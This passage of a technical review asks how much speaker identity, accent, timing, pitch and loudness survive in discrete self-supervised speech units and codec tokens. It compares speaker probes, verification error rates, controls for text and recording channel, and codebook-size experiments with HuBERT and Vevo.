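with V as a fraction, so that a score of 1.95 becomes 0.0195. Sicherman and Adi do not report how many speakers this measurement covered. Assume 40, all equally frequent, which is the number in each of LibriSpeech's small "clean" sets. H(S) is then log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. With K = 200, H(Z) is at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so each frame carries at most 0.0195 × 13.0 / 2 ≈ 0.13 bits about the speaker.

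| K | Speaker V-measure | Bits about the speaker per frame (upper limit) | Speakers identified from an utterance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.08 | 48.1 |
| 200 | 1.95 | 0.13 | 65.2 |
| 2,000 | 5.15 | 0.42 | – |

Ten seconds of speech contain 500 frames. At 0.13 bits each, they add up to about 63 bits, while identifying one of 40 speakers takes only 5.3 bits. The assumed number of speakers matters little here. With all 2,484 speakers in LibriSpeech, a frame would carry at most 0.18 bits and identifying a speaker would take 11.3 bits, still far below the sum over 500 frames.

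Simple addition overstates the total, mainly because neighbouring frames are correlated. The total cannot exceed 5.3 bits, since there is no more uncertainty to remove. If the [f] of "first" lasts five frames and all five get the same unit, the last four add almost nothing to the first. A crude correction is to count each speech sound once. At 65 milliseconds a sound, ten seconds hold about 150 sounds, which gives 19 bits for K = 200 and 6 bits for K = 50. These figures are still too high, because a voice that shifts one vowel into an unusual cluster will probably shift the next one too, so the second shift adds less information. The figure for K = 50 is only just above the 5.3 bits needed, which fits a probe that is right less than a third of the time.

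V-measure counts how often each unit occurs with each speaker but ignores the order of the units, so a probe that uses order may find speaker information that V-measure misses.

Speakers are much easier to tell apart by their unit counts in longer recordings. Suppose unit 12 makes up 4% of one speaker's frames and 6% of another's. A single frame with unit 12 hardly favours either speaker, but over 500 frames the expected counts are 20 and 30. If the frames were independent, the count would vary by chance by about 4 frames, and the gap of 10 would be fairly strong evidence. If units instead come in runs of three, the variation rises to about 8 frames and the gap is much weaker evidence. But small differences in many of the other 199 units can together be enough to distinguish the speakers.

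A single label can contain a lot of speaker information if it describes the whole utterance. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* examines SD-HuBERT, a descendant of HuBERT that summarises each utterance in one vector and assigns it to a category. On LibriSpeech test recordings, knowing the category removed 61% of the uncertainty about the speaker, compared with at most 2.4% for one frame's unit with K = 200, by the estimate above. The summary vector is much like a weighted average over frames, in which the changing speech sounds tend to cancel out and the constant voice remains. Part of the 61% may be an artefact if there are many categories for few utterances, just as PNMI reaches 1 when every frame has its own unit.

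### Identifying a speaker from a known group

The experiments with 40 speakers are closed-set identification, in which a probe is trained on recordings of a fixed group of people and then predicts which of them produced a new recording. Training and test recordings must therefore come from the same speakers, but LibriSpeech's standard subsets each contain different people. In *textless-lib*, which presents a software library for working with units, Kharitonov, Copet and colleagues (2022) therefore split the 2,703 utterances of one subset, dev-clean, at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing.

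Sicherman and Adi describe training their probe on dev-clean and testing it on test-clean, which share no speakers. Every accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/270, so they most likely also held out a tenth of dev-clean.

A trait that many people share is easier to test properly than speaker identity, because the probe can be tested on speakers who weren't in its training data. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026), a study of privacy in sound sensors for buildings, tests for both speaker identity and sex. For speaker identity, it divides the utterances of the 40 test-clean speakers between training and testing. For sex, it trains on the 40 dev-clean speakers and tests on the test-clean speakers, where always guessing the more common sex is right 53% of the time.

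Training the probe for longer can change the conclusion. Kharitonov and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer for five passes through the data. It identified 99% of speakers from HuBERT's continuous features, but 11% from 50 units, 19% from 100, 29% from 200 and 48% from 500. They concluded that quantisation "adds some speaker-invariance, justifying its use". Sicherman and Adi trained a similar probe for 100 passes and got more than twice the accuracy at 50, 100 and 200 units. The two groups also fitted k-means on different recordings, so longer training may not explain the whole gap. Still, Sicherman and Adi's 30% accuracy at 50 units rules out the near-anonymity that a reader could easily infer from the 11% alone.

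Merging redundant clusters improved HuBERT's ABX scores but removed little speaker information from its units. In Sicherman and Adi's experiments, merging units according to how often they replaced one another cut the speaker probe's accuracy from 64% to 23% on 200 CPC units, but only from 65% to 63% on 200 HuBERT units. With 50 HuBERT units, all three merging methods raised the probe's accuracy slightly.

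The histogram probe in *Where Does Timbre Hide?* can identify speakers even though it ignores the order of the units. The recordings come from 20 speakers in AISHELL-1, a corpus of Mandarin speech, so chance is 5% if each speaker has the same number of recordings. The table shows the percentage of recordings attributed to the right speaker.

| HuBERT layer | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 500 | K = 1,000 |
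|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 68.5 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 46.5 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 84.0 | 92.7 |
| 6 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 | 87.3 | 96.2 |
| 9 | 37.7 | 52.0 | 64.7 | 75.2 | 88.5 |
| 12 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 84.2 |

The lowest score, 37.7%, is more than seven times chance. Accuracy rises with K in every layer, by 34 to 53 percentage points from 50 to 1,000 units. This is more than the gap between the best and worst layers at any one K, which is 12 to 23 points. With 1,000 units from layer 6, the histogram does nearly as well as continuous features averaged over the recording, which reach 99.5% in HuBERT's best layer and 95.3% in its last. EnCodec's tokens give 53.5% with the first codebook and at most 68.8% with several combined.

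These accuracies can't be compared directly with Sicherman and Adi's, because picking one speaker out of 20 is easier than picking one out of 40, and the language and recordings differ too.

The same study also helps explain why the voice is so hard to remove. It rebuilt recordings with one speaker's spectral envelope (the broad shape of the spectrum, set by the vocal tract) and another speaker's F0. As measured by one speaker-recognition network, a recording that kept the speaker's envelope retained 79% of the original similarity to that speaker, and one that kept only the F0 retained 26%. With a second network, the figures were 92% and 82%. The spectral envelope also distinguishes one vowel from another, so a cluster boundary that separates two vowels may also separate two people's versions of the same vowel.

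A classifier may also use cues that people hardly notice. In a listening test with 45 people, recordings with everything below 8 kHz removed scored 1.24 out of 5 for sounding like the same speaker, although classifiers could still identify speakers from such high bands. HuBERT's input is sampled at 16 kHz and doesn't include those frequencies, but the result is still a reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of how recognisable a voice will sound to a listener.

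### Verifying speakers the probe has never met

A closed-set probe may learn traits of its 20 or 40 speakers that don't help distinguish other people. Speaker verification is a stricter test because the network has to compare recordings of speakers it wasn't trained on.

The network gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and accepts the pair as the same person if the score is above a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 same-person pairs and 1,000 different-person pairs. With the threshold at 0.6, the network wrongly rejects 120 same-person pairs and wrongly accepts 290 different-person pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.7 results in 200 errors of each type, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. Perfect recognition would give an EER of 0%, and chance is 50%.

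A 20% equal error rate (EER) would be far too high for a voice lock, since one stranger in five would get in, but it is still a serious threat to anonymity. An attacker could narrow 1,000 candidates to about 200 and keep the right person among them four times out of five.

Duret, Esteve and Parcollet (2024) ran this test on k-means units in *Analyzing Speech Unit Selection for Textless Speech-to-Speech Translation*. They used VoxCeleb1, a collection of over 100,000 utterances by 1,251 celebrities in online videos. No speaker appears in both the training and test sets. Their verifier gives each unit a trainable vector and passes the sequence of vectors to ECAPA-TDNN, a network widely used for speaker recognition. The table shows the EER, in per cent, for units from HuBERT Base.

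| K | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 20.7 | 19.1 |
| 512 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |
| 1,024 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 16.5 |

All of these are far below 50%, so the units carry information that helps to recognise both unfamiliar speakers and those in a known group. They carry much less of it than the continuous features do. In *WavLM* (2021), a verifier using HuBERT Base's continuous features had an EER of 0.99% on VoxCeleb1. That verifier combined all the layers and had a second, larger corpus available, so quantisation does not account for the whole difference.

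Codebook size matters less for verification than it did with the histograms, and in layer 8 it makes no difference. Layer 12 gives the most accurate verification at every K, but it was the worst layer for identifying speakers from histograms of 1,000 units, so one probe is not enough to choose a layer for hiding speakers. It is hard to say what causes this reversal, because the verifier uses the order of the units and the histogram probe doesn't, and the corpora also differ in language and recording conditions.

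Some units do come close to hiding the speaker. Duret and colleagues also tested SAMU-XLSR, a multilingual model trained to bring its output close to a text model's representation of the same sentence. Units from its last layer had EERs of about 46%. But a speech recogniser using those units got roughly 70% of the characters wrong, which suggests that the units had also lost much of the content, or at least didn't keep it in a form the recogniser could use.

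The most recent verification study tested EnCodec's codec tokens instead of HuBERT units, but its results affect how to interpret all such tests. Liang, Li and Lee (2026), in *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens*, trained the same kind of verifier on three inputs. The EER was 2.21% with filterbanks (a standard measure of the energy in each frequency band), 2.57% with filterbanks computed from audio that EnCodec had encoded and decoded, and 3.38% with the tokens themselves. The decoder works from the tokens alone, so the tokens must contain whatever information the second verifier used, and the third verifier failed to extract some of it.

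Liang and colleagues then trained the token verifier to produce the same speaker vector for each recording as an already trained filterbank verifier. This lowered its EER to 2.25%, almost as low as with the original audio. The choice of network had an even larger effect. ResNet34, a design borrowed from image recognition, did nearly as well as ECAPA-TDNN on filterbanks, but had an EER of 7.55% on the tokens, or 4.03% with the extra training. ResNet34 detects patterns across neighbouring frequency bands. Shuffling the bands nearly doubled its error on filterbanks, but shuffling the dimensions of the token vectors made hardly any difference, which suggests that those dimensions had no useful order.

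The EER for one set of tokens ranged from 2.25% to 7.55%, depending only on the verifier and how it was trained. If HuBERT units behave similarly, a better verifier would lower Duret and colleagues' EERs of 16% to 21%, and those figures understate how much speaker information the units hold.

Bitrate still limits how well speakers can be verified. In a larger experiment by Liang and colleagues, with verifiers trained on 5,994 speakers, the EER rose from 1.05% at 24,000 bits a second to 1.53% at 6,000, 3.06% at 3,000 and 9.24% at 1,500. An earlier codec-based verifier had an EER of 19.32% at 1,500 bits a second. HuBERT units with K = 1,024 use only 500 bits a second, and Duret and colleagues' best EER with them was 16.5%, after training on fewer speakers. These studies are only loosely comparable, but their results don't support the idea that codec tokens keep the voice and HuBERT units drop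 it.

### Controls for text, recording channel and speaking rate

A probe can recognise a speaker from units that contain no information about the voice, because the words alone can identify the speaker. Researchers who build anonymisers, which disguise a voice while keeping the words, encountered this problem with LibriSpeech, where different speakers usually read from different books.

In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025) trained the text model BERT to verify LibriSpeech speakers from transcripts alone. Its average EER was 33.7% for women and 36.3% for men, but an average can hide speakers who are much easier to recognise. One speaker's EER was 1.6%, because words such as "church", "Vatican" and "heretics" recurred in that speaker's recordings. Another was recognisable by the words "meat", "salad" and "casserole". Some speakers had EERs above 50%, which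 raise the average, so Gaznepoglu and colleagues recommend capping each speaker's EER at 50% before averaging.

In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) used phones, which are closer to what units encode. They compared LibriSpeech with EdAcc, a corpus of conversations in many English accents. The verifiers were trained on LibriSpeech in both cases.

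| Input to the verifier | EER on LibriSpeech (%) | EER on EdAcc (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Phones and their durations | 23.7 | 39.0 |
| Phones only | 30.4 | 42.1 |

Units that encoded the phones perfectly and nothing else would therefore still do much better than chance on LibriSpeech. Neither Sicherman and Adi nor Kharitonov and colleagues report a control for this, and some of the 30% accuracy with 50 units may come from the text of the books. Text is unlikely to explain the rise to 65% with 200 units, because the V-measure for phonemes increases only slightly over the same range. However, finer units may describe the text in more detail than the V-measure reflects.

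The direct control is to train the same probe on a phone transcript of the same recordings and measure how much better it does with units. Another control is to use recordings in which everyone reads the same sentences. Conversational speech also helps, as the EdAcc figures show.

Speaker probes also need a control for the recording channel. If one speaker's room has an echo or their microphone hums, the units may reflect that. A random split like the one in *textless-lib* is likely to put sentences from the same recording session into both the training and test sets, so the probe can score well by using the room acoustics or microphone noise. Splitting by session avoids this where the corpus has several sessions per speaker. A quick check is to run the probe on the pauses alone. If the units assigned to silence identify the speaker, the probe is using the channel.

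Speaking rate is a property of the speaker, but deduplication removes it, so it matters whether a probe relies on it. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, represented LibriSpeech recordings as sequences of phones and their durations, without any audio. The EER was 24.2% when each side of the comparison had one utterance, 5.9% with four and 1.8% with eight. The verifier also received the phones, so these results include the effect of the text. A simpler method, which compares only the average duration of each phone, had EERs of 41.9%, 32.2% and 26.0% for the same numbers of utterances.

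The equivalent test for units is to run the probe on the full string and again on the deduplicated one. A drop in accuracy indicates that the probe was using timing. Timing also affects histograms, because a drawn-out vowel adds more frames to its bin.

A verification score is misleading without the amount of speech used to calculate it. Tomashenko and colleagues found an EER of 24% for one sentence, but someone who speaks eight sentences to the same service is almost as easy to recognise as from an ordinary recording. The one-sentence score alone would make the speaker seem fairly safe.

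### Accent as pronunciation and identity

All these tests treat speaker and content as separate, but an accent is part of both. The Glaswegian woman, for example, pronounces the r in "first". A system that discards everything about the speaker might replace her accent with a standard one, and a system that keeps every phonetic detail will reveal where she grew up.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much accent information discrete tokens contain, using VCTK, a corpus of English speakers with many native accents. They took features from three 24-layer models: HuBERT Large, the same model after further training on speech recognition, and Whisper. They quantised the features with a VQ-VAE, a small network that compresses each vector into one entry of a codebook and learns to rebuild the original vector from it. Unlike k-means, a VQ-VAE can transform the features before it assigns them to clusters.

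The first test is an accent version of ABX. X might be the word "first" spoken by a Scot, A the same word spoken by another Scot, and B the same word spoken by someone from southern England. The tokens fail if X is closer to B than to A. The three recordings always come from different people, so that A and X can't match just because they share a voice. A companion test for speaker information keeps the word and accent the same, with A and X from one person and B from another.

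Many words sound much the same in two accents and would only add noise. Zhong and colleagues therefore took the 100 most frequent words and kept the 10% of word and accent-pair combinations that GenAID, an accent-recognition network, separated best. The selection makes phonetic sense, since accents differ in the r of "first" and "work", the t of "Scottish" and "last", and how far speakers reduce the unstressed vowels of "however" and "other". On a separate set of speakers, GenAID's features had an ABX error of 9.87%, which shows that the task is possible, though GenAID has an advantage on words it helped to choose.

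The second test is cross-accent voice conversion. Zhong and colleagues trained a vocoder on 45 speakers with four accents. The vocoder is a network that turns tokens and a label for the desired speaker into a waveform. They then gave it tokens from 46 speakers with 12 accents, some of which were in the training data, along with the label of one of four southern English speakers. If a Scottish speaker's tokens produce the southern speaker's voice with a Scottish accent, the tokens encoded the accent. If the result sounds southern, either the tokens had lost the Scottish accent or the vocoder overrode it. For most measurements, they used sentences that all VCTK speakers read, so differences in text could not affect the scores.

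They scored the output's similarity in accent with GenAID, in voice with a WavLM-based speaker recogniser, and in pronunciation with a phone recogniser. These measures overlap somewhat because the speaker recogniser also responds to accent.

With 1,024 tokens, the source speaker's voice was easiest to recover from HuBERT layer 3 and became steadily harder to recover in later layers. Accent was strongest in layers 6 and 9, and phonetic detail in layers 9 and 12. Accent therefore falls between speaker and content, as expected, since it belongs to both.

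The ABX test gave different results. Accent was hard to detect in every layer, and the best layer was 12, which had already lost some of the accent. The results may differ partly because ABX on discrete tokens depends on whether the tokens match, as described above, while a vocoder can learn that several different tokens all indicate a Scottish r. Zhong and colleagues concluded that ABX cannot reliably identify the best layer for generating speech.

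Training on speech recognition removed accent information, especially from the later layers. Tokens from Whisper and the retrained HuBERT preserved less accent information than tokens from the original HuBERT. This is probably because "first" is spelled the same way in a transcript whether or not the speaker pronounces the r, so representing the difference doesn't help a recogniser. Voice-imitation systems that use a recogniser's tokens to produce clear words may therefore struggle to reproduce the target speaker's accent.

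### Does a smaller codebook strip out voice and accent?

Speaker information rises with K, so one way to try to remove it is to lower K. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a voice-imitation system, *Vevo*, on that idea. They divide speech into timbre, style (which includes accent and emotion) and linguistic content, and argue that shrinking the codebook removes them in that order. If so, a codebook of the right size would keep content and style but not timbre, and a much smaller one would keep only content.

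One experiment quantised layer 18 of HuBERT Large with a VQ-VAE at several codebook sizes. For each size, a model was trained to generate speech from the tokens of one recording, the source, in the voice of another, the reference. If the output still resembles the source speaker, the tokens contain information about that speaker's voice. The correlation between the F0 of the output and that of the source recording was used to measure how much style survives.

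| Input | K | Similarity to source speaker | Similarity to reference speaker | F0 correlation with source | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous features | – | 0.505 | 0.250 | 0.824 | 5.3 |
| VQ-VAE | 16,384 | 0.306 | 0.398 | 0.826 | 6.8 |
| VQ-VAE | 4,096 | 0.236 | 0.403 | 0.797 | 6.9 |
| VQ-VAE | 1,024 | 0.249 | 0.418 | 0.764 | 7.0 |
| VQ-VAE | 32 | 0.161 | 0.426 | 0.706 | 9.7 |
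| VQ-VAE | 8 | 0.109 | 0.392 | 0.675 | 21.8 |
| k-means | 1,024 | 0.150 | 0.398 | 0.734 | 11.5 |

Zhang and colleagues chose 4,096 tokens for content and style and 32 for content alone. The first steps fit their account, since quantisation with 16,384 tokens removes much of the source voice and leaves the F0 correlation intact.

After that, the order is less clear. Real recordings of the source and reference speakers have a similarity of 0.087, so any similarity above that is leakage. Going from 16,384 tokens to 4,096 reduces the leakage from 0.219 to 0.149, and going from 4,096 to 32 reduces it to 0.074. The second step removes as much of the voice as the first, so the tokens meant to carry only content and style still contained much of the timbre. The second step also lowers the F0 correlation and raises the word error rate, which looks more like timbre, pitch and content being lost together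 than one after another.

The k-means row also shows that what the tokens keep depends on the quantisation method as well as the number of tokens, K. The source voice leaks slightly less with 1,024 k-means units than with 32 VQ-VAE tokens, but much more with 1,024 VQ-VAE tokens. Results for one method don't carry over to the other.

Zhong and colleagues dispute the claim. When they varied the codebook size K from 32 to 2,048 in three combinations of model and layer, accent, voice and phonetic detail all became easier to recover as K grew. Reducing K from 1,024 to 32 increased the phonetic distance from the source by about 20%. In their view, a small codebook loses some of every kind of information rather than filtering out particular kinds.

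They then designed two sets of tokens as alternatives to Vevo's. To preserve accent, they used layer 9 of HuBERT. To remove it, they used 256 tokens from layer 18 of the HuBERT trained for speech recognition. For Vevo's content and style tokens they used K = 8,192, although the *Vevo* paper settles on 4,096.

| Tokens | Accent similarity to source | Accent similarity to target | Speaker similarity to target | Word error rate (%) |
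|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vevo, content and style (HuBERT layer 18, K = 8,192) | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.950 | 4.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues, content and accent (HuBERT layer 9, K = 8,192) | 0.954 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 3.4 |
| Vevo, content (HuBERT layer 18, K = 32) | 0.814 | 0.937 | 0.965 | 8.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues, content (retrained HuBERT layer 18, K = 256) | 0.808 | 0.951 | 0.967 | 5.2 |

The last two rows are the best evidence against relying on a small codebook. Both sets of tokens remove the source accent about equally well, but the recogniser gets 8.2% of the words wrong with Vevo's tokens and 5.2% with the others. Shrinking the codebook removes accent, but it loses more content than changing the model does.

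The figures give weaker support to another of Zhong and colleagues' conclusions, that the choice of layer matters far more than K. Cutting K from 8,192 to 32 in layer 18 lowers the accent similarity to the source by 0.078, while moving from layer 9 to layer 18 with K fixed at 8,192 lowers it by 0.062. The two effects are therefore about equal when K is reduced 256-fold, but Zhong and colleagues base their conclusion on a wider range of layers and a narrower range of K.

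Listeners largely agreed with the automatic scores. On a five-point scale, they rated how well the converted speech preserved the source accent. For speakers from the American Midwest, the score was 2.39 with Vevo's tokens and 3.61 with tokens from layer 9. The corresponding scores were 3.16 and 3.59 for Scots, and 2.81 and 3.39 for speakers from Oceania. When the aim was to adopt the target's southern English accent, tokens from the retrained HuBERT scored 3.15 and Vevo's scored 2.82.

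Besides making claims about codebooks, *Vevo* presents a system that converts accents. When Zhang and colleagues had it imitate both the voice and the style of a reference speaker, listeners rated the accent 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.55 when it imitated only the timbre. They acknowledged that their codebook sizes may not be optimal and that the 32 content tokens may still carry some accent. The system generates a new accent from the reference recording, so it can succeed even if the tokens it starts from still carry some of the old one.

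In Zhong and colleagues' results, listeners found the output from layer 9 tokens, which kept the accent, less like the target speaker than the output from Vevo's tokens (2.65 compared with 3.18). The layer 9 tokens may have carried over some of the source speaker's voice along with the accent. Or the listeners, although told to ignore accent, may have found it hard to believe that a familiar southern English voice with a Scottish accent belonged to the same person. Recordings that could settle the question are scarce, because speech corpora rarely include one person speaking in two accents.

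## Testing the units for pitch, loudness, timing and tone

When the Glaswegian woman says "nine" to correct her listener, she raises her pitch, speaks louder and lengthens the vowel. The units for her speech may reflect only some of these changes, so it makes little sense to ask whether units keep "prosody" as a whole. Onda and colleagues observe that findings on this question conflict. They think this is because most tests measure how well a later system performs, which depends on that system and its training data as well as on the units. The studies also tested different parts of prosody, which probably explains some of the conflict.

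### Timing and repeated units

Timing is the simplest part, because a longer sound covers more frames and so gets more units. Here is an invented example of "nine", said first plainly and then with emphasis:

| | Full string | Deduplicated | Durations in frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 8 40 40 40 17 8 8 | 8 40 17 8 | 2 3 1 2 |
| Emphatic | 8 8 8 40 40 40 40 40 40 17 17 8 8 8 | 8 40 17 8 | 3 6 2 3 |

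The full strings last 160 and 280 milliseconds, so a language model or vocoder can distinguish the two versions. Deduplication makes the strings identical, and the difference in timing is lost unless the system also stores the durations, as in *Text-Free Prosody-Aware Generative Spoken Language Modeling* (2021).

Even the full string measures time only in whole frames, so lengthening an average speech sound by a tenth usually adds no unit.

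Choi, Kim and Chung (2025) estimated speaking rate from the units alone in *Dub-S2ST*, a system for dubbing speech into another language. They divided the length of the deduplicated string by the length of the full one, so higher values mean faster speech. In the example, this gives 4/8 = 0.50 for the plain version and 4/14 ≈ 0.29 for the emphatic one. On French recordings, the ratio had a correlation of 0.61 with syllables per second, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in speaking rate. They then changed the number of repeats in the English translations to match the French ratios, keeping the units in the same order. This raised the correlation between the syllable rates in the two languages from 0.24 to 0.52.

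A vocoder that receives the full string of units, including repeats, closely reproduces the timing of the original speech. In *Prosodically Enhanced Foreign Accent Simulation by Discrete Token-based Resynthesis* (2025), the phonemes in the output lasted almost exactly as long as those in the input. This was a drawback for that project because a foreign accent also affects timing, so the system needed an extra module to alter the repeats.

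In *Speaking Style Conversion in the Waveform Domain Using Discrete Self-Supervised Units*, Maimon and Adi (2022) trained a network to predict the durations that deduplication removes, given the deduplicated units and a label for the target speaker. They tested it on the two fastest and two slowest speakers in VCTK. Compared with keeping the source speaker's repeats, the predicted durations reduced the error in the total length of the recordings by 31%, but the error in the length of individual phonemes by only 8%. The word error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.9%.

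The predictor therefore learned each speaker's overall tempo much better than the length of particular sounds. It cannot detect that the speaker stressed "nine" unless the remaining units happen to reflect the stress.

Timing is also easier to recover than pitch from the tokens of Mimi, the codec whose first codebook is trained to imitate WavLM. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) reports that classifiers using these tokens identified the correct class 92.3% of the time for duration, 15.5% for pitch and 8.1% for pitch movement. All three results are above chance, but the tasks have different numbers of classes, so the percentages may exaggerate the difference between timing and pitch.

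### Changing only the pitch or the loudness

Pitch and loudness can affect the units only by moving a frame's vector into another cluster. Onda and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used WORLD, a signal-processing vocoder that splits a recording into its F0, its spectral envelope and a measure of how noisy the sound is, and can rebuild the recording from these three parts. By altering one part before rebuilding, they could change a single property of the speech:

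- Multiplying F0 by 1.15 during one word raises that word's pitch by 15%, or about 2.4 semitones.
- Multiplying the spectral envelope by 2.2 during one word makes that word louder.
- Stretching the envelope along the frequency axis imitates a change in the length of the vocal tract, so the voice changes and the melody doesn't.

They compared each altered recording with one that the WORLD vocoder had analyzed and resynthesized without changes, so any distortion from the vocoder is present in both.

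The measure is the token error rate, which works like a word error rate. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original string of units into the other, divided by the length of the original. If 8 8 40 40 40 17 8 8 becomes 8 8 40 41 41 17 8 8, two of the eight units have changed and the rate is 25%. The rate doesn't depend on how similar units 40 and 41 are.

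The table gives the token error rates, in per cent, for HuBERT Base on sentences from TIMIT. Onda and colleagues fitted one set of clusters on LibriSpeech and another on MEAD, a corpus of emotional speech. The rates for pitch cover only the frames of the altered word.

| Layer | K | One word's pitch raised, LibriSpeech clusters | One word's pitch raised, MEAD clusters | Different speakers, LibriSpeech clusters | Different speakers, MEAD clusters |
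|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 | 61.6 |
| 12 | 100 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 71.0 | 71.8 |

A 300-millisecond word has 15 frames, each with one unit. With the usual LibriSpeech clusters from layer 12, raising the word's pitch by 15% changes about one of its 15 units at K = 100 and about two at K = 2,000. When two people read the same sentence, 44% of the units differ at K = 100 and 71% at K = 2,000.

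That gap overstates how much more the units depend on the voice than on pitch. Real speakers also differ in pronunciation and prosody, so some of the 44% comes from prosody. Because the readings had different lengths, Onda and colleagues had to deduplicate the strings before comparing speakers, which shortens long stretches of agreement and so tends to raise the rate. Regional accent seems to contribute little, since pairs of speakers from the same region differed almost as much as other pairs.

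### Relative and absolute changes

In another comparison, Onda and colleagues raised the pitch or loudness of the whole sentence by the same factor they had used for the single word. They again counted changes only within that word, where the audio was identical in the two conditions. The units from HuBERT and two related models, ContentVec and data2vec, changed more when the word alone was higher or louder. The features therefore partly reflect how a word compares with its surroundings.

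The contrast was sharpest for loudness. Making the whole sentence louder changed almost none of the units, probably because these models normalise their input or early features. Suppose a model subtracts the mean μ of the waveform and divides by its standard deviation σ, as data2vec does. If someone turns up the recording level by a factor g, every sample x becomes gx, and

$$\frac{gx-g\mu}{g\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

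If a whole recording is scaled by a constant factor, normalising it by its mean and standard deviation cancels the factor, so the network receives the same input. If only one word, such as "nine", is louder, the mean and standard deviation change much less, and the word still stands out. For HuBERT, Onda and colleagues point to a normalisation step after the convolutional layers. Such units are therefore a poor guide to a recording's absolute level, but they can still reflect a word that is louder than its neighbours.

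The result for pitch was similar but weaker, and normalising the level cannot explain it. It probably comes from the training task, since learning to predict hidden frames from their surroundings can lead a model to represent each frame relative to the rest. emotion2vec, a model trained on emotional speech, also has a training objective based on the average over the whole utterance, and its units responded more strongly to changes in the whole sentence.

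### Clustering on emotional speech

The readers in LibriSpeech mostly sound neutral, so k-means is unlikely to separate excited and calm versions of a sound. MEAD has much more of this variation. Fitting the clusters on MEAD instead of LibriSpeech, with the same HuBERT model and 30 hours of speech in each case, raised pitch sensitivity in layer 10 from 5.9% to 7.1% at K = 100. It made no difference in layer 12 at K = 2,000.

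The clusters also became more sensitive to the speaker, by 6 percentage points in layer 10 at K = 100, so emotional training data did not increase sensitivity to prosody alone. MEAD's sentences are based on TIMIT, the corpus used for the test, so some of the increase may come from the matching text.

Onda and colleagues smoothed the vectors from layer 12 before clustering, replacing each one with the average of the vectors around it. With 2,000 clusters and a window of 9 or 11 frames (180 or 220 milliseconds), the units became more sensitive to prosody and less sensitive to the speaker. Shorter windows made them less sensitive to both.

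All these results measure how often units change, and Onda and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the units does not necessarily mean the edited property can be decoded from them. A frame near the boundary between two clusters may switch units after almost any disturbance. If higher pitch turns unit 40 into 41 in one word and 41 into 40 in the next, the token error rate rises, but a listener or a network learns nothing about pitch from those changes. An edit that leaves the whole string unchanged gives a more conclusive result, because no decoder can detect that edit from the units.

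### Decoding emphasis

A decoding test checks whether a probe can identify from the units which word the speaker emphasised. In *Segmentation-Variant Codebooks for Preservation of Paralinguistic and Prosodic Information*, Sanders, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with HuBERT Large on a corpus of sentences in which speakers stress a particular word. A linear probe labelled each frame as prominent or not. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of frames labelled prominent that are prominent) and recall (the share of prominent frames that the probe finds), and a perfect score is 1.

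They also trained a probe to recognise four emotions in IEMOCAP, a corpus of acted and spontaneous conversations. The table gives the F1 scores for both tasks. The third row shows their own method, which adds units for longer stretches of speech.

| Input | Prominence | Happy | Sad | Angry | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 500 | 0.115 | 0.070 | 0.304 | 0.272 | 0.429 |
| K = 2,000 | 0.249 | 0.045 | 0.417 | 0.298 | 0.401 |
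| Segment-level codebooks | 0.305 | 0.169 | 0.640 | 0.614 | 0.591 |
| Continuous features | 0.704 | 0.188 | 0.638 | 0.660 | 0.632 |

A linear probe can recover much of the information about emphasis from the continuous features, but far less from ordinary units. A larger codebook helps with prominence, but scores for happy and neutral speech are slightly lower with 2,000 units than with 500. Happiness is hard to detect even from continuous features, so clustering is not the main obstacle.

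The probe is very weak, however. It is linear and receives one frame at a time, so with 500 units it can only give each unit a fixed score for prominence. It cannot detect lengthening, one of the main signs of emphasis, because that would require information about repeated units, such as unit 40 occurring six times in a row. The probe in the last row has an advantage because a continuous vector can include information about neighbouring frames. A sequence model might recover much more from the same units.

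Low F1 scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how common prominence is. If 10% of the frames were prominent, labelling every frame prominent would give a precision of 0.10, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18. A score of 0.115 could then mean the probe rarely predicted prominence.

### How segment-level codebooks work

Sanders and colleagues use forced alignment to find where each phone and word begins and ends. For the word "nine", they average the continuous vectors over each of its three phones, over the whole word, and over the sentence that contains it. K-means then assigns a unit to each average and to each single frame, using separate 500-entry codebooks for frames, phones, words and sentences. The system averages the centroids of each frame and its phone, word and sentence to produce one input per frame.

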